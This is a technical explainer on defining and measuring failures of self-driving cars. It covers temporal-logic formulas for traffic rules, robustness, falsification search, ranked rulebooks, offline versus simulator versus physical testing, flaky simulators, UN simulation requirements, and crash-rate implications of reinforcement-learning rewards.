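Regulators could measure agreement between examiners by having two of them assess the same recordings independently. Suppose each fails 10 drives out of 100 and they give the same verdict on 88. Two examiners who each failed 10 drives at random would still agree on 82 on average. Cohen's kappa, a standard measure that corrects for chance, is (0.88 − 0.82)/(1 − 0.82), or about 0.33, where 1 means perfect agreement. Of the 16 drives that at least one examiner failed, both failed only four, so whether a manufacturer's car passed on any of the other 12 would have depended on which examiner assessed it.

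## Writing failure conditions as formulas a program can check

A program that checks a recording against a formula gives the same result every time, whereas two examiners watching that recording may disagree. Signal temporal logic (STL) is a language for writing such formulas. Tuncali and colleagues used it to write requirements for a simulated self-driving car, then had a program search for situations in which the car violated them.

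### Signals, comparisons and time

A signal is a quantity that has a value at each moment of a drive, such as the car's speed. Let *e* be the example car's cross-track error, its distance from the middle of the lane, in metres. The comparison *e* < 0.85 is true or false at each moment. If the car is parallel to the lane, the comparison becomes false when the car reaches the lane marking.

STL adds terms for time. "Always", written □, requires a condition to hold at every moment. "Eventually within 2 seconds", written ◇[0,2], requires it to hold at least once in the next two seconds. "Until" requires one condition to hold up to the moment another becomes true. For example, a rule might require a car to stay stopped until a school bus folds in its stop arm. Formulas can also contain "and", "or", "not" and "if … then", which is written →.

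A strict lane-keeping rule is

□(*e* < 0.85)

and a rule that any departure is corrected within two seconds is

□(*e* ≥ 0.85 → ◇[0,2](*e* < 0.85))

Suppose the car drifts outwards at 0.5 m/s until *e* is 1.2 m, then returns at the same rate. It is over the line for 1.4 seconds, so it fails the strict rule and passes the lenient one. If it drifted and returned at 0.3 m/s, it would be over the line for 2.3 seconds and fail both.

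Under the lenient rule, a car could repeatedly leave the lane for 1.9 seconds and come back for a tenth of a second, and it would still pass. Ending the formula with ◇[0,2]□[0,3](*e* < 0.85) prevents this, because the car must then return within two seconds and stay inside for three. Like any rule with a delay, the formula also needs a wider limit that applies immediately.

### Robustness

The robustness of a run measures by how much it passed or failed, with positive values for passes and negative values for failures. For the comparison *e* < 0.85, the robustness at each moment is the margin, 0.85 − *e*. "Always" takes the lowest margin in the drive, and "eventually" takes the highest in its time window. "And" takes the lower of two values, "or" takes the higher, and "not" reverses the sign. "If A then B" means "not A, or B".

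For the strict rule, the lowest margin is 0.85 − 1.2 = −0.35 m. For the lenient rule, the program finds the best margin in every two-second window and keeps the worst one. The worst window is centred on the peak. At 0.5 m/s, the car is 0.7 m from the middle of the lane at both ends of that window, so the robustness is 0.85 − 0.7 = 0.15 m.

| Drive that peaks at 1.2 m | Time over the line | Strict rule | Lenient rule |
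|---|---|---|---|
| Drifts and returns at 0.5 m/s | 1.4 s | −0.35 m | +0.15 m |
| Drifts and returns at 0.3 m/s | 2.3 s | −0.35 m | −0.05 m |

Robustness values are hard to compare when a formula mixes units. If a car has 0.3 m to spare on its position and 2 m/s to spare on its speed, "and" returns the smaller number, 0.3. If position is measured in centimetres, the first margin becomes 30, so the result is 2 instead. Testers can avoid this by dividing each margin by an amount that would matter on the road, such as half a metre or 3 m/s.

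### Five requirements for a simulated car

Tuncali and colleagues wrote five requirements in STL:

- The car never collides with an object.
- A sensor detects each visible object within a set time, unless the object goes out of view first.
- The error in a visible object's estimated position does not stay large for longer than a set time.
- A sensor fault does not lead to a collision.
- The car does not brake hard for long without a predicted collision, or brake and release repeatedly.

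Under the formula for the fourth requirement, a run fails if the sensor misses or misplaces a visible object for a set period and a collision follows soon afterwards. Engineers can use this order of events to decide where to look, though it does not prove that the sensor fault caused the collision. For the fifth requirement, the team defined hard braking as more than half of the available force. A run fails if the car releases its brakes three times with less than half a second between each release. One simulated car did this during a left turn, at 5.46, 5.6 and 5.85 seconds.

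Tuncali and colleagues warn that the collision rule can be too strict when other road users behave adversarially. A program that controls the pedestrian and searches for violations will walk the pedestrian into the car, and no driver could prevent some of those collisions. The researchers suggest applying the rule only to stationary objects, or adding assumptions about when the car should be able to avoid a collision. The RSS safe distance or a reference driver could supply such an assumption.

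### Searching for failures

Falsification is the search for a run with negative robustness. Robustness helps the search program choose what to try next, which a pass-or-fail result does not. If the car misses a pedestrian by 3 m, and by only 1 m when the pedestrian walks slightly faster, the program can try an even faster pedestrian. It simulates a scenario, calculates the robustness, changes the scenario and repeats these steps until the robustness is negative or the time runs out. Tuncali and colleagues used simulated annealing, a method that sometimes accepts a change for the worse so that the search does not get stuck.

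One of their scenes resembles the example road. A pedestrian walks out in front of a parked car while the self-driving car approaches at 10 to 30 m/s. The team varied the speeds, the model of the parked car, and the colours of the parked car and the pedestrian's clothes, which can affect whether a neural network detects them. They first ran 195 tests across many combinations of these settings, and the self-driving car broke the collision rule in 67. They then ran 300 more simulations, starting from passing tests with low robustness, and found five further failures.

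The success rate fell from about one in three to one in 60, but the second search began with situations the car had handled. Only a random search from the same starting points could show how much the robustness values helped. In a harder scene, where an oncoming car ran a red light, the search found a failure after 58 simulations. The self-driving car had misjudged the other car's position and braked too late.

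Like a contact test, the collision rule does not distinguish a collision at 10 km/h from one at 40 km/h, because the distance to the pedestrian is zero in both. A search for the worst collisions therefore needs a formula that includes impact speed.

*LawBreaker* (2022) applied this kind of search to Chinese traffic law and found that Baidu's driving software, Apollo, violated 14 laws. Version 6.0 violated more laws and had more accidents than version 5.0. Developers could catch such a decline by checking every release against the same formulas.

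### Translating traffic law into logic

In *Formalization of Interstate Traffic Rules in Temporal Logic*, Maierhofer, Rettinger and colleagues translated rules for German motorways in four steps. They collected the rules from legislation, an international convention and court decisions, then restated each one precisely in ordinary language so that lawyers could check it. They then defined the terms a program would have to measure and combined them into formulas in metric temporal logic, which is related to STL but gives only true or false results.

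German law requires drivers to keep enough distance to stop safely if the vehicle in front brakes suddenly. In the formal version, a car must keep a calculated safe distance from any vehicle ahead in its lane, unless that vehicle cut in during the last three seconds. The researchers chose the three-second limit, which is not in the law, along with many other numbers. For example, they count a car as in congestion if at least three vehicles ahead in its lane are moving at 10 km/h or less.

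Courts sometimes supply a number that a traffic law leaves out. German law requires an overtaking driver to travel at a "substantially higher" speed, and court rulings had set the difference at 10 km/h for lorries. *Formalizing Traffic Rules for Machine Interpretability* (Esterle, Gressenbuch and Knoll, 2020) uses the same value for cars.

They also found a contradiction in the law. Traffic on a motorway has priority over traffic joining it, but where a lane ends, drivers must let vehicles from that lane merge in turn. The law does not make merging in turn an exception to the priority rule. A program cannot follow both rules where they overlap, so legislators or courts would have to decide between them.

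In *Formalization of Intersection Traffic Rules in Temporal Logic*, Maierhofer, Moosbrugger and Althoff extended the approach to intersections with traffic lights, with signs, and with neither.

### How often people break the formal rules

Maierhofer and colleagues checked their motorway rules on recordings of more than 2,500 vehicles. About 63% always kept the safe distance, 78% kept to the speed limit and 95% avoided unnecessary braking. Only 37% obeyed every rule. The violation rates for the individual rules add up to about 65%, close to the 63% of vehicles that broke at least one rule, so few vehicles can have broken more than one.

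The safe distance was lenient because it assumes a reaction time of 0.3 seconds, which is faster than most people can manage. For two cars travelling at 30 m/s, the required gap is about 11 m, but it would be about 32 m with a reaction time of one second. However, a vehicle failed if it was too close even for a moment.

Esterle and colleagues instead measured the share of time in violation, assuming a reaction time of one second. Drivers were too close to the vehicle ahead about 8% of the time at a German merge and 4% at a Chinese one. About a quarter of lane changes at both merges left too little room for the vehicle behind. The violation rate for lane changes fell almost to zero when the researchers divided the time in violation by the total recording time, because each lane change counts for only a moment. The failure rate should use only the occasions when the rule applied, as with stopped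 school buses.

A formula of the form "if A then B" is true whenever A is false, so testers should report how often A happened. In the motorway recordings, for example, every vehicle obeyed the rule on forming an emergency lane in congestion, but only because the situation never arose.

Recordings of human drivers can also be used to check the formulas. Esterle and colleagues suggest that a violation rate close to 100% would probably mean the formula is wrong. A rate of 37% is harder to interpret, because many ordinary drivers do follow too closely. Loosening the rule until most of them pass would lower the standard from a "careful and competent" driver to an average one.

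### Formulas drafted by language models

Writing these formulas by hand takes experts in both law and logic, and someone has to revise them whenever the law changes. In *TR2MTL*, Manas, Zwicklbauer and Paschke (2024) had language models translate traffic rules into metric temporal logic, with a person involved. *Generating Safety-Critical Driving Scenarios from Role-Typed Signal Temporal Logic Specifications* (2026) uses formulas drafted by language models to create dangerous test scenarios.

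*Structured Four-Stage Legal Translation* (Zin, Fungwacharakorn and colleagues, 2026) tested GPT-4.1 on 20 rules that German courts had derived from one road marking, the solid white line. The model had to identify who must do what, describe the scene, and then write the rule in Prolog, a logic programming language. It translated 15 rules correctly, compared with 12 when it worked from examples without these steps. GPT-4.1 dates from 2025, so newer models may well do better.

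Some of the problems came from the law itself. The model translated "safe distance" faithfully, as a term with that name but no number, so the result can't be run as a test. The model also did not reliably record which rule takes priority when two conflict.

Determining when a rule applies is a separate problem. In *Towards Lawful Autonomous Driving*, Jian, Yu and colleagues (2026) used a small language model, Qwen3-8B, to match 310 provisions of Chinese traffic law to the situations they cover. Without extra training, the model found 96% of the correct situations, but only 19% of its matches were right. For example, it often matched pedestrian crossings to provisions that merely mentioned traffic lights. After the team trained it on a structured list of situations, 76% of its matches were right and it still found 95% of the correct situations. A test built on these matches would still apply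 many rules in the wrong situations and record failures that never happened.

### Ranking rules that conflict

Suppose the van on the example road is parked further out, taking up 2 m of the 3.5 m lane, and the line in the middle of the road is solid. The car cannot fit through the remaining 1.5 m, so it must block traffic or cross the line. If a tester joins the rules against these with "and", every drive will fail, including the best one. Hajieghrary, Walter and colleagues (2026), in *Real-Time Rulebook-Aware Nonlinear MPC for Autonomous Driving with Priority-Biased Tiered Slacks*, describe such conflicts as routine.

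In *Liability, Ethics, and Culture-Aware Behavior Specification using Rulebooks* (2019), Censi, Slutsky and colleagues at the self-driving car company nuTonomy proposed ranking the rules. Each rule gives a drive a score, which is zero if the car obeyed the rule fully and rises with the size of the violation. When every rule has its own rank, the evaluator compares two drives on the highest-ranked rule where their scores differ, and the drive with the lower score is better.

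The table scores four ways of dealing with the van, if the car should leave a metre between itself and the van.

| What the car does | Collision | Blocks traffic | Clearance missing | Crosses the line by |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waits behind the van | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Passes 0.5 m from the van, road clear | 0 | 0 | 0.5 m | 0.8 m |
| Passes 1 m from the van, road clear | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1.3 m |
| Passes 1 m from the van and hits an oncoming car | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1.3 m |

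If the columns run from the most important rule to the least, passing at 1 m on a clear road is best. If crossing the line matters more than clearance but less than blocking traffic, passing at 0.5 m is best. If crossing the line matters more than both, the car should wait. The collision is the worst option under all three rankings. Censi and colleagues think such priorities should ideally come from national regulations, after public debate.

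A rulebook can also leave two rules unranked. If it doesn't rank clearance against line crossing, both ways of passing on a clear road are better than waiting, but neither is better than the other. A regulator could use this to require the car to pass without prescribing how.

An evaluator could turn a ranking into a failure condition by failing the car if a clearly better option was available. A car that pulled out in front of oncoming traffic would fail, and so would one that waited behind the van for hours on an empty road. A car that crossed the line carefully would pass. The evaluator would have to simulate the alternatives, so the result would depend on which ones they chose.

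The scores also have to fit the law. One of the German rules in the study by Zin and colleagues forbids crossing a solid line to overtake a vehicle that is waiting to turn left. If the blocking score counts every stopped vehicle, a car following the rulebook would cross the line to pass that vehicle too. The score should count only vehicles that are parked or broken down, and the software may have to guess which those are.

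Strict ranking can give perverse results because the smallest violation of a higher rule outweighs any violation of a lower one. In an example from Censi and colleagues, avoiding collisions that are the car's fault ranks above avoiding other collisions, so the car hits an obstacle in its own lane instead of swerving into an oncoming vehicle. Under the same ranking, a car would hit a pedestrian who had stepped out illegally if the only alternative were to scrape another car. Ranking harm to people above fault would prevent this. Censi and colleagues suggest scoring such harm by the kinetic energy transferred to human bodies.

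Hajieghrary and colleagues use weights instead of a strict ranking. Their controller adds up squared violations, with much larger weights for safety rules than for comfort rules. With weights of 100 and 1, for example, a safety violation of 0.1 would add as much to the total as a comfort violation of 1, so the controller could allow a small safety violation to avoid a large enough comfort violation. They accept this partly because a strict ranking would require several successive calculations each time the car updates its plan, ten times a second. An evaluator judging a recorded drive has no such time limit, so strict ranking suits evaluation better, provided that trivial violations score zero.

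*ScenicRules* (2026), a benchmark that scores driving software with ranked rules, reports that its rankings align well with human judgements of driving.

### What the formulas leave out

Traffic law often allows an action if the driver has a good reason, but a formula can include only the reasons its author thought of. In the motorway rules, braking harder than 2 m/s² with no vehicle ahead in the lane counts as unnecessary. This is sensible on a motorway, but on the example road it would fail a car that brakes for the pedestrian beside the van. The author could add exceptions for pedestrians, balls rolling into the road and police officers' hand signals, but the next test might still include a good reason to brake that the formula omits.

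A program that checks a formula also treats the recorded signals as exact. Robustness shows how large the measurement errors can be without changing the verdict. A drive with a robustness of −0.35 m under the strict lane rule remains a failure as long as every measured distance is wrong by less than 0.35 m. If the measurements can be wrong by 0.1 m, a drive with a robustness of +0.05 m may have been a failure, and the tester should report it as undecided.

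This margin does not help with gross errors in the data. Kurenkov, Marvi and colleagues (2024), in *Traffic and Safety Rule Compliance of Humans in Diverse Driving Situations*, checked four collections of recorded traffic and found that between 0.04% and 1.76% of road users crossed a solid line. In one collection, some vehicles appeared more than 3 m over the line, probably because their recorded outlines had the wrong size or pointed the wrong way. The same collection contained speeds of almost 100 m/s. A program would have reported both as violations by a wide margin.

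Missing data cause the opposite error. If the sensors never detected a pedestrian, the recording contains no distance to that person, so the drive passes any formula about keeping clear of pedestrians. The requirement that a sensor detect every visible object has the same weakness, because checking it requires an independent record of what was there. A simulator provides that record, but a car on a public road usually has only its own sensors.

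## Measuring failure in the network, the simulator and the real vehicle

Developers can look for failures in a driving network's outputs, in a simulator or on a real vehicle. Checking the outputs on recorded images is quick and endangers nobody, but the network doesn't control a car. In a simulator it does, though the physics and scenery are approximations. Tests on a real vehicle avoid those approximations, but they are slow and expensive, and a failure can injure someone.

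### Testing the network alone

In an offline test, the tester usually averages the differences between the network's outputs on recorded images and those of a human or expert driver. This average does not depend on the order in which the errors occur.

At 20 m/s, a steady heading error of one degree takes the example car to the lane marking in about 2.4 seconds. If the error instead switches between one degree right and one degree left every 0.1 seconds, the average absolute error is still one degree, but the car stays within about 3.5 cm of its course.

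A steady error in the steering angle is worse than one in the heading, because a car with its wheels turned keeps turning. If the example car has 2.7 m between its axles and its front wheels stay one degree off straight, it follows a curve with a radius of about 155 m. Without tyre slip, it would reach the marking in about 0.8 seconds. An offline test cannot show whether the network would steer back, because the recorded images follow the human driver's path.

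Codevilla, López and colleagues (2018), in *On Offline Evaluation of Vision-based Driving Models*, measured how well offline errors predict driving. They trained 45 steering networks that differed in training data, depth and other settings, and tested them at several stages of training. Each network attempted 25 trips in CARLA, through a town it had not trained in, while an expert program controlled the speed. Among the better half of the networks, the correlation between offline mean squared steering error and the share of completed trips had a magnitude of only 0.39, so the error accounted for about 15% of the variation in success.

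Two of the networks had similar average errors, but one crashed on every trip and the other completed most of them. The network that crashed had made a large, brief mistake in a turn, which barely affects an average over thousands of images.

The team also added up errors over consecutive images, which should reveal a steady drift, but surprisingly this did not improve the correlation. When the test included two extra cameras facing 30 degrees to the left and right, the correlation with squared error rose to 0.77. A car that has made a mistake also faces the wrong way, and its recovery depends on how the network responds to views that rarely appear in recordings of good driving.

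### Comparing offline and closed-loop verdicts

*Comparing Offline and Online Testing of Deep Neural Networks* (Haq, Shin and colleagues, 2019) describes a drive on which a network's steering error stayed below one degree on every image. With the same network in control, the car strayed more than 1.5 m from the centre of its lane.

Ul Haq and colleagues later tested three networks in 90 scenarios each. They counted a network as failing offline if its average error reached 2.5 degrees, and as failing in the closed loop if the car moved about a metre from the centre of its lane.

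| Network | Same verdict | Passed offline, failed in closed loop | Failed offline, passed in closed loop |
|---|---|---|---|
| Autumn | 49 | 40 | 1 |
| Chauffeur | 33 | 57 | 0 |
| Komanda | 36 | 53 | 1 |

Of the 194 drives that passed offline, 150 (77%) failed in the closed loop, only slightly below the 83% failure rate for all drives. An offline failure was more informative than an offline pass. Of the 76 drives that failed offline, 74 also failed in the closed loop, and in the other two the road ended while the car was still drifting.

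The result also depends on how the limit on steering error relates to the limit on distance. The 2.5-degree limit corresponds to a drift of one metre in 2.7 seconds at 30 km/h. At 72 km/h, the same drift in the same time gives about 1.1 degrees, so no single limit on steering error can match a fixed limit on distance at every speed.

Ul Haq and colleagues then looked for types of scenario in which offline testing could replace closed-loop testing. They ran more than 700 scenarios in about 350 hours, but found no rule that predicted agreement between the two kinds of test with a probability above 71%.

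### Newer end-to-end networks

The networks in those studies only steered. Many newer end-to-end systems also control speed and combine camera images with lidar, but their offline errors are still poor predictors of how well they drive. *Scalable Offline Metrics for Autonomous Driving*, from October 2025, tested 82 versions of one such system, TransFuser, on 36 CARLA routes averaging 1.5 km.

In a 2018 study, two offline measures were among the best, correlating at about 0.65 with the share of completed trips. A later study used CARLA's driving score instead, so its figures are only roughly comparable. The first measure checks only whether the network chose left, right or straight ahead, and its correlation with the driving score was 0.22. The second counts errors that are large relative to the correct steering angle, and its correlation was 0.56.

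The 2025 paper proposes giving more weight to errors on images where the network is uncertain. To estimate uncertainty, the researchers run the network several times on the same image, randomly switching off some of its internal units each time, and measure how much the outputs vary. This weighting raised the correlation to 0.69. Estimating uncertainty from several separately trained networks raised the correlation to 0.80 but required more computation.

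A correlation of 0.69 still leaves about half of the variation in driving scores unexplained. A developer could use the measure to choose which of 20 networks to try in a simulator first, but not to approve one for the road. The weighted error also lost its advantage when the team drove a radio-controlled car through a pedestrian plaza, where the plain average error in steering and speed correlated better with the driving score.

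### Simulators that change their verdict

A simulator should give the same result each time it runs the same scenario with the same driving software. In practice, many tests are flaky, meaning they pass on some runs and fail on others with no change to the scenario or the software.

In *Evaluating the Impact of Flaky Simulators on Testing Autonomous Driving Systems*, Amini, Naseri and Nejati (2023) ran 4,100 random tests ten times each. Most tests had four requirements: staying in the lane, keeping clear of other vehicles, keeping clear of pavements and objects, and reaching the destination. The table gives the range across these requirements.

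| Simulator and driver | Tests whose verdict changed between runs |
|---|---|
| BeamNG, lane keeping on an empty road | 1% |
| CARLA with Pylot, a modular system | 0% to 6% |
| CARLA with its built-in driver | 4% to 16% |
| CARLA with TransFuser | 0% to 40% |
| BeamNG with its built-in driver, in traffic | 22% to 74% |

In one CARLA test, Pylot avoided a bicycle on one run and hit it on another. In a different test, CARLA's built-in driver drove normally on one run, but on another it left the road, entered a parking lot and crashed into a building.

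Amini and colleagues watched recordings of 40 flaky tests. Only one showed something physically impossible, the streets disappearing from under the car. The others involved unstable steering or small differences in timing, such as in when a traffic light changed. Similar variation occurs on real roads, so the researchers advise against discarding these tests.

Flakiness also affects how many failures a search finds. In one comparison, running each test once revealed 19 cases in which Pylot hit or almost hit another vehicle. Running each test ten times and keeping the worst result revealed 66. A paper may therefore report more failures than others because its search method is better, or just because each test was run more times.

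Osikowicz, McMinn and Shin, in *Simulation Nondeterminism and Its Impact on Flaky Tests for Autonomous Driving Systems*, found the same problem with a newer end-to-end driver, TransFuser++. They ran 220 short CARLA scenarios ten times each, and the number of violations varied between runs in 96 of them, or 44%. This measure also counts variation that leaves the pass/fail verdict unchanged, such as one collision in one run and two in another. In MetaDrive, a simpler simulator, only 3 of 1,000 scenarios varied, but the difference can't be attributed to the simulator alone because the team also used different scenarios and a different driver.

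They also looked for when repeated runs began to differ. In 217 of the 220 CARLA scenarios, the runs diverged within the first three sets of sensor readings, which suggests that the differences arise from how CARLA sets up a scenario. Small differences can grow. In one scenario, a neighbouring car sometimes pulled ahead before cutting in, which led to a severe crash. In other runs it stayed further back, and the self-driving car recovered from a milder collision.

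Collisions with other vehicles were among the least repeatable results. A known collision-detection fault in this version of CARLA may be partly responsible. The counts for running stop signs and failing to yield to emergency vehicles never varied.

### Verdicts near the threshold

Flakiness depends on the failure condition as well as the simulator. Suppose the example car's largest cross-track error varies between 0.80 and 0.90 m from run to run. The test is flaky if the limit is 0.85 m, but passes every time if the limit is 1.75 m. *Machine Learning-based Test Selection for Simulation-based Testing of Self-driving Cars Software* reports that between 1% and 5% of tests were flaky, depending on the definition of a failed test. The researchers discarded these tests, which makes the dataset cleaner but tends to remove borderline cases, where a small change decides whether the car fails.

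It is better to run each test several times and report the share of failures. Suppose the example car hits the pedestrian beside the van on 30% of runs. If a developer changes the software and runs the test once, it has a 70% chance of passing even if the change did nothing. The chance of ten passes in a row would be less than 3%.

To find the cause of a failure, a developer needs to reproduce it exactly. *DeFT* (Huai, Chen and colleagues, 2026) recorded the messages between the modules of a driving system and replayed them to the planning module. This consistently reproduced all 658 collision failures from the original tests. With an end-to-end network, a developer could replay the camera images instead, but this would not separate a planning mistake from a perception mistake.

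### Second opinions from simulators and people

Test results can also depend on the simulator. Stocco and colleagues cite earlier work in which results from two simulators agreed poorly. *Simulator Ensembles for Trustworthy Autonomous Driving Systems Testing* (2025) discusses combining results from several simulators, on the expectation that a result is more reliable when the simulators agree.

Counting only the failures that two simulators agree on can exclude real ones. Suppose each simulator reveals 80% of the failures that would occur on the road, and that they miss failures independently. Counting only the failures that appear in both would find 64% of the real ones, while counting those that appear in either would find 96%, along with more false alarms. It makes sense to investigate the failures that appear in both first, but the rest should not be ignored. Two simulators can also be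 wrong in the same way, for example if neither includes the spray from a lorry's wheels.

People can check whether a test's pass or fail verdict makes sense. In *How does Simulation-based Testing for Self-driving Cars match Human Perception?* (2024), Birchler and colleagues used virtual reality to place 50 people inside simulated cars in BeamNG and CARLA. The participants rated how safe and how realistic each test was, and in some tests they could influence the car's behaviour. Their ratings of passing and failing tests varied with the complexity of the scene and with whether they could influence the car, neither of which an automatic lane check measures.

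The automatic verdict may still be right when people disagree with it. Passengers may feel safe in a car that follows another too closely, and uneasy in one that brakes firmly for a good reason. But if most people consider a drive unsafe even though it passed the automatic check, the requirements may be missing something, such as a speed limit beside parked cars.

### From a simulator to a small car

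Stocco and colleagues built a virtual copy of a 1:16 scale car and its track for *Mind the Gap!* to find out whether simulated failures also occur on a physical car. The real track was 11 m long and 52 cm wide, and the car drove at up to 1.4 m/s. The team matched the virtual camera's height, field of view and frame rate to those of the real camera.

The study trained two networks for each of three designs (DAVE-2, Chauffeur and Epoch), one on 30 laps of manual driving in the simulator and the other on 30 laps of manual driving on the real track. All six networks then completed 50 laps without leaving the track. Because the virtual and physical cars used separately trained networks, later differences between them could come from the training data as well as from the simulator.

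The researchers then altered the camera images while the cars drove. They used 19 types of corruption, such as blur, fog and changes in brightness, each at five strengths. This gave 95 laps per network design in each environment, or 570 in total. Another 72 laps used adversarial attacks, which add a pattern to the image that pushes the steering to one side. The table covers the laps with corrupted images and gives the simulator's figure before the physical car's.

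| Network | Laps with any departure | Laps that ended off the track | Average severity |
|---|---|---|---|
| DAVE-2 | 57, then 66 | 41, then 57 | 6.0, then 8.2 (+37%) |
| Chauffeur | 63, then 68 | 46, then 66 | 6.9, then 8.9 (+29%) |
| Epoch | 77, then 72 | 65, then 68 | 9.2, then 9.4 (+2%) |

The size of the gap between the simulator and the physical car depends on what counts as a failure. Across the three designs, the physical car left the track on 206 laps, only 5% more than the virtual car's 197. But it failed to return to the track on 191 laps, 26% more than the virtual car's 152. A team that counted every departure as a failure might conclude that its simulator was accurate, although the simulator overestimated the car's ability to recover.

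Adversarial attacks had the opposite effect. With Chauffeur, the virtual car failed on 8 of 12 attacked laps and the physical car on none. The attacks may work less well on real images because those are noisier and more varied. A simulator can therefore produce too few failures under one kind of disturbance and too many under another, so no single correction factor would fix its results.

*Mind the Gap!* also compares each simulated lap with its physical counterpart, and reports a match, meaning the same severity score, in 58% of the corrupted-image tests. The physical car had the worse score in 27% of the tests, and the virtual car did in 15%. Two laps that both ended off the track match only if they did so in the same sector, so the 58% is not the share of tests with the same pass or fail verdict.

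### What transferred and what did not

Before disturbing the images, the researchers compared how the simulated and physical cars drove under ordinary conditions. The distributions of their steering angles were statistically indistinguishable, but the distributions of their positions on the track differed. The physical car followed a less smooth path, with sharper corrections. The researchers suggest that this is because real images are harder to interpret and the motors respond with a delay. Comparing only the steering angles would have given the impression that the simulator reproduced the car's behaviour well.

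The team trained the network that estimated the physical car's position on simulator images converted to look realistic. They knew the car's position in each simulator image. The estimates were off by 2.3 cm on average, about 4% of the track's width. A similar relative error in the example car's 3.5 m lane would be about 16 cm.

The study also tested a way to reduce physical testing. Of 86 laps that succeeded in the simulator, 25 (29%) failed on the physical car. The researchers then selected the laps on which the network's uncertainty in the simulator was above the median.

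| Simulated passes | Selected for the physical car | Skipped |
|---|---|---|
| Succeeded on the physical car | 21 | 40 |
| Left the track and recovered | 4 | 0 |
| Ended off the track | 17 | 4 |

Selecting by uncertainty halved the number of physical tests and still found 21 of the 25 failures. A random selection of the same size would have found about 12. The paper describes the missed failures as just 5%, which is their share of all 86 laps. They are 19% of the laps that ended off the track, a better measure of what a developer would overlook. Uncertainty seems useful for ordering physical tests, but skipping the low-uncertainty ones would be risky with a car that carries people.

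The study is still valuable as a direct comparison, but it used one small car on one empty track, with three networks that only steered. The small car's physics also differ from a full-size car's. Relative to its size, the model car at 1.4 m/s moves as fast as a full-size car at 22 m/s. In a bend with a 1 m radius, it needs a sideways acceleration of about 2 m/s². A full-size car at 22 m/s in a bend 16 times as large would need about 30 m/s², far more than its tyres could provide. The model car is therefore a reasonable test of whether a network can follow a lane, but not of skidding, braking distance or reactions to other road users.

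### Full-size cars and reconstructed streets

Published comparisons with full-size cars are rarer. In 2020, Daniel Fremont, Edward Kim and colleagues simulated a car running Baidu's Apollo software, then repeated selected tests with a real car on a closed track in California. More than 90% of the tests that were safe in simulation were also safe on the track, but only slightly more than 60% of those that were unsafe in simulation were also unsafe on the track. These results give more reason to trust simulated passes than the small-car results do, but there were few track runs and the software was modular. The 2025 study of uncertainty-weighted errors used only small vehicles in its physical tests and left full-size cars to future work.

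Whether simulated images are realistic enough depends on the network being tested. Ul Haq and colleagues matched 92 simulated sequences to parts of a real dashcam video. For the networks Autumn and Komanda, the average steering error differed by less than 2.5 degrees between the real and simulated images in about 96% of the pairs. For Chauffeur, the difference was that small in only 66% of the pairs, and in all the others the error was larger on the simulated images. The same simulator would therefore produce more false failures for Chauffeur than for the other two.

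Neural rendering can narrow this gap. Developers record a real street with cameras and lidar, then fit a model that can generate images from positions the recording car never occupied. They can add or move other vehicles and let the driving software control the car. *NeuroNCAP* (Ljungbergh et al., 2024) uses this method to stage potential collisions based on European crash-avoidance tests. End-to-end planners that did well on ordinary recorded drives had serious failures in these closed-loop tests.

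The generated images are usually most accurate near the path of the recording car. This is a problem for testing lane departures, because a failing car moves away from that path. If the image becomes distorted when the example car is 2 m off course, a tester cannot easily tell whether the network would have recovered with a clear view. Tyre grip, steering delays and the reactions of other drivers come from separate models, and each must be checked against the real world even if the images are realistic.

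### What the UN rules require of a simulator

Regulators accept simulated evidence because not every dangerous situation can be staged safely on a road. UN Regulation No. 157 allows manufacturers to use simulation, particularly for scenarios that are difficult to test physically. Manufacturers must show the simulation tool's scope, its validity for the scenario in question, and how its results correlate with physical tests.

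The 2026 UN rules also require manufacturers to show that a simulation is credible before they rely on it in the safety case. This covers the whole toolchain, including the models of the vehicle, its sensors and other road users. The UN forum's earlier guidelines on validating automated driving assess five properties:

- capability, or what the toolchain can simulate and where its limits are;
- accuracy, or how closely it reproduces real measurements;
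- correctness, or whether its data and algorithms are sound;
- usability, or whether the staff have the training and procedures to use it properly;
- fitness for purpose, or whether it suits the particular vehicle and its ODD.

Suppose a manufacturer wants to use simulation to show that the example car stops for the pedestrian beside the van. It could stage the scene at several speeds on a track with a dummy, and compare where the real and simulated cars stop. If the stopping points differ by up to 1 m, a simulated stop 0.5 m short of the pedestrian is not good evidence of a pass. The manufacturer should test that case physically or record it as undecided. It should also run each simulated case several times, because a single close match could be luck.

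The comparison has to use the same quantity as the failure condition. A lane-keeping simulator needs to reproduce the car's position, since cars with matching steering angles followed different paths in the small-scale experiment. The comparison also has to cover the driving conditions in the claim, because good agreement on a dry road in daylight does not support a claim about heavy rain at night.

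A new version of the driving network can require a new comparison even if the simulator has not changed. Chauffeur made larger errors on simulated images for which Autumn's errors were small, and a retrained network might also respond to those images differently from the previous version.

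## Using failure conditions to train, score and monitor learned controllers

Once a program can check a failure condition, developers can use it for more than testing. They can train a network to avoid failures, rank networks by how well they avoid them, or build a monitor that warns of a failure during a drive. Gaps in the definition are then more serious. A test that ignores driving on the wrong side of the road only misses that fault, but training a network to do well on that test can make the fault more common, because the network isn't penalized for it and may make faster progress that way.

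### Rewards and the crash rates they allow

In reinforcement learning, a network drives many simulated trips and receives a numerical reward for what happens at each step. Training adjusts the network to increase the total reward. Suppose a developer gives 1 point per kilometre and subtracts 100 points per collision. A car that crashes once every 100 km then scores zero, the same as a car that stays parked, and a car that crashes any less often scores higher than a parked one.

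Knox, Allievi and colleagues (2021), in *Reward (Mis)design for Autonomous Driving*, turned this comparison into a check for any reward function. They consider a trip that reaches its destination, a trip that ends in a crash halfway, and a car that stays parked. If *G* is the total reward and *p* is the share of trips that succeed, driving and parking score the same when

*G*(parked) = *p* × *G*(success) + (1 − *p*) × *G*(crash)

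There are then *p*/(1 − *p*) successful trips for every crash, plus the half trip before the crash. The distance per collision is therefore (*p*/(1 − *p*) + 0.5) times the trip length. In the example, a successful 10 km trip earns 10 points and a crash halfway earns 5 − 100 = −95. This gives 9.5 successful trips per crash, or 100 km including the half trip.

American police record roughly one crash per 800,000 km of driving. The developer would have to raise the penalty from 100 points to 800,000 to move the break-even point to that rate.

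Knox and colleagues reviewed 19 papers on reinforcement learning for driving and could compare the rewards for crashing and staying parked in nine. In seven of the nine, a trip that ended in a crash halfway earned more reward than staying parked. Even under the strictest reward function, driving had the same expected reward as staying parked at a crash rate 2,000 times the review's estimate for drunk 16- and 17-year-old drivers in the United States. One of the nine papers was about a racing game, where road safety standards do not apply.

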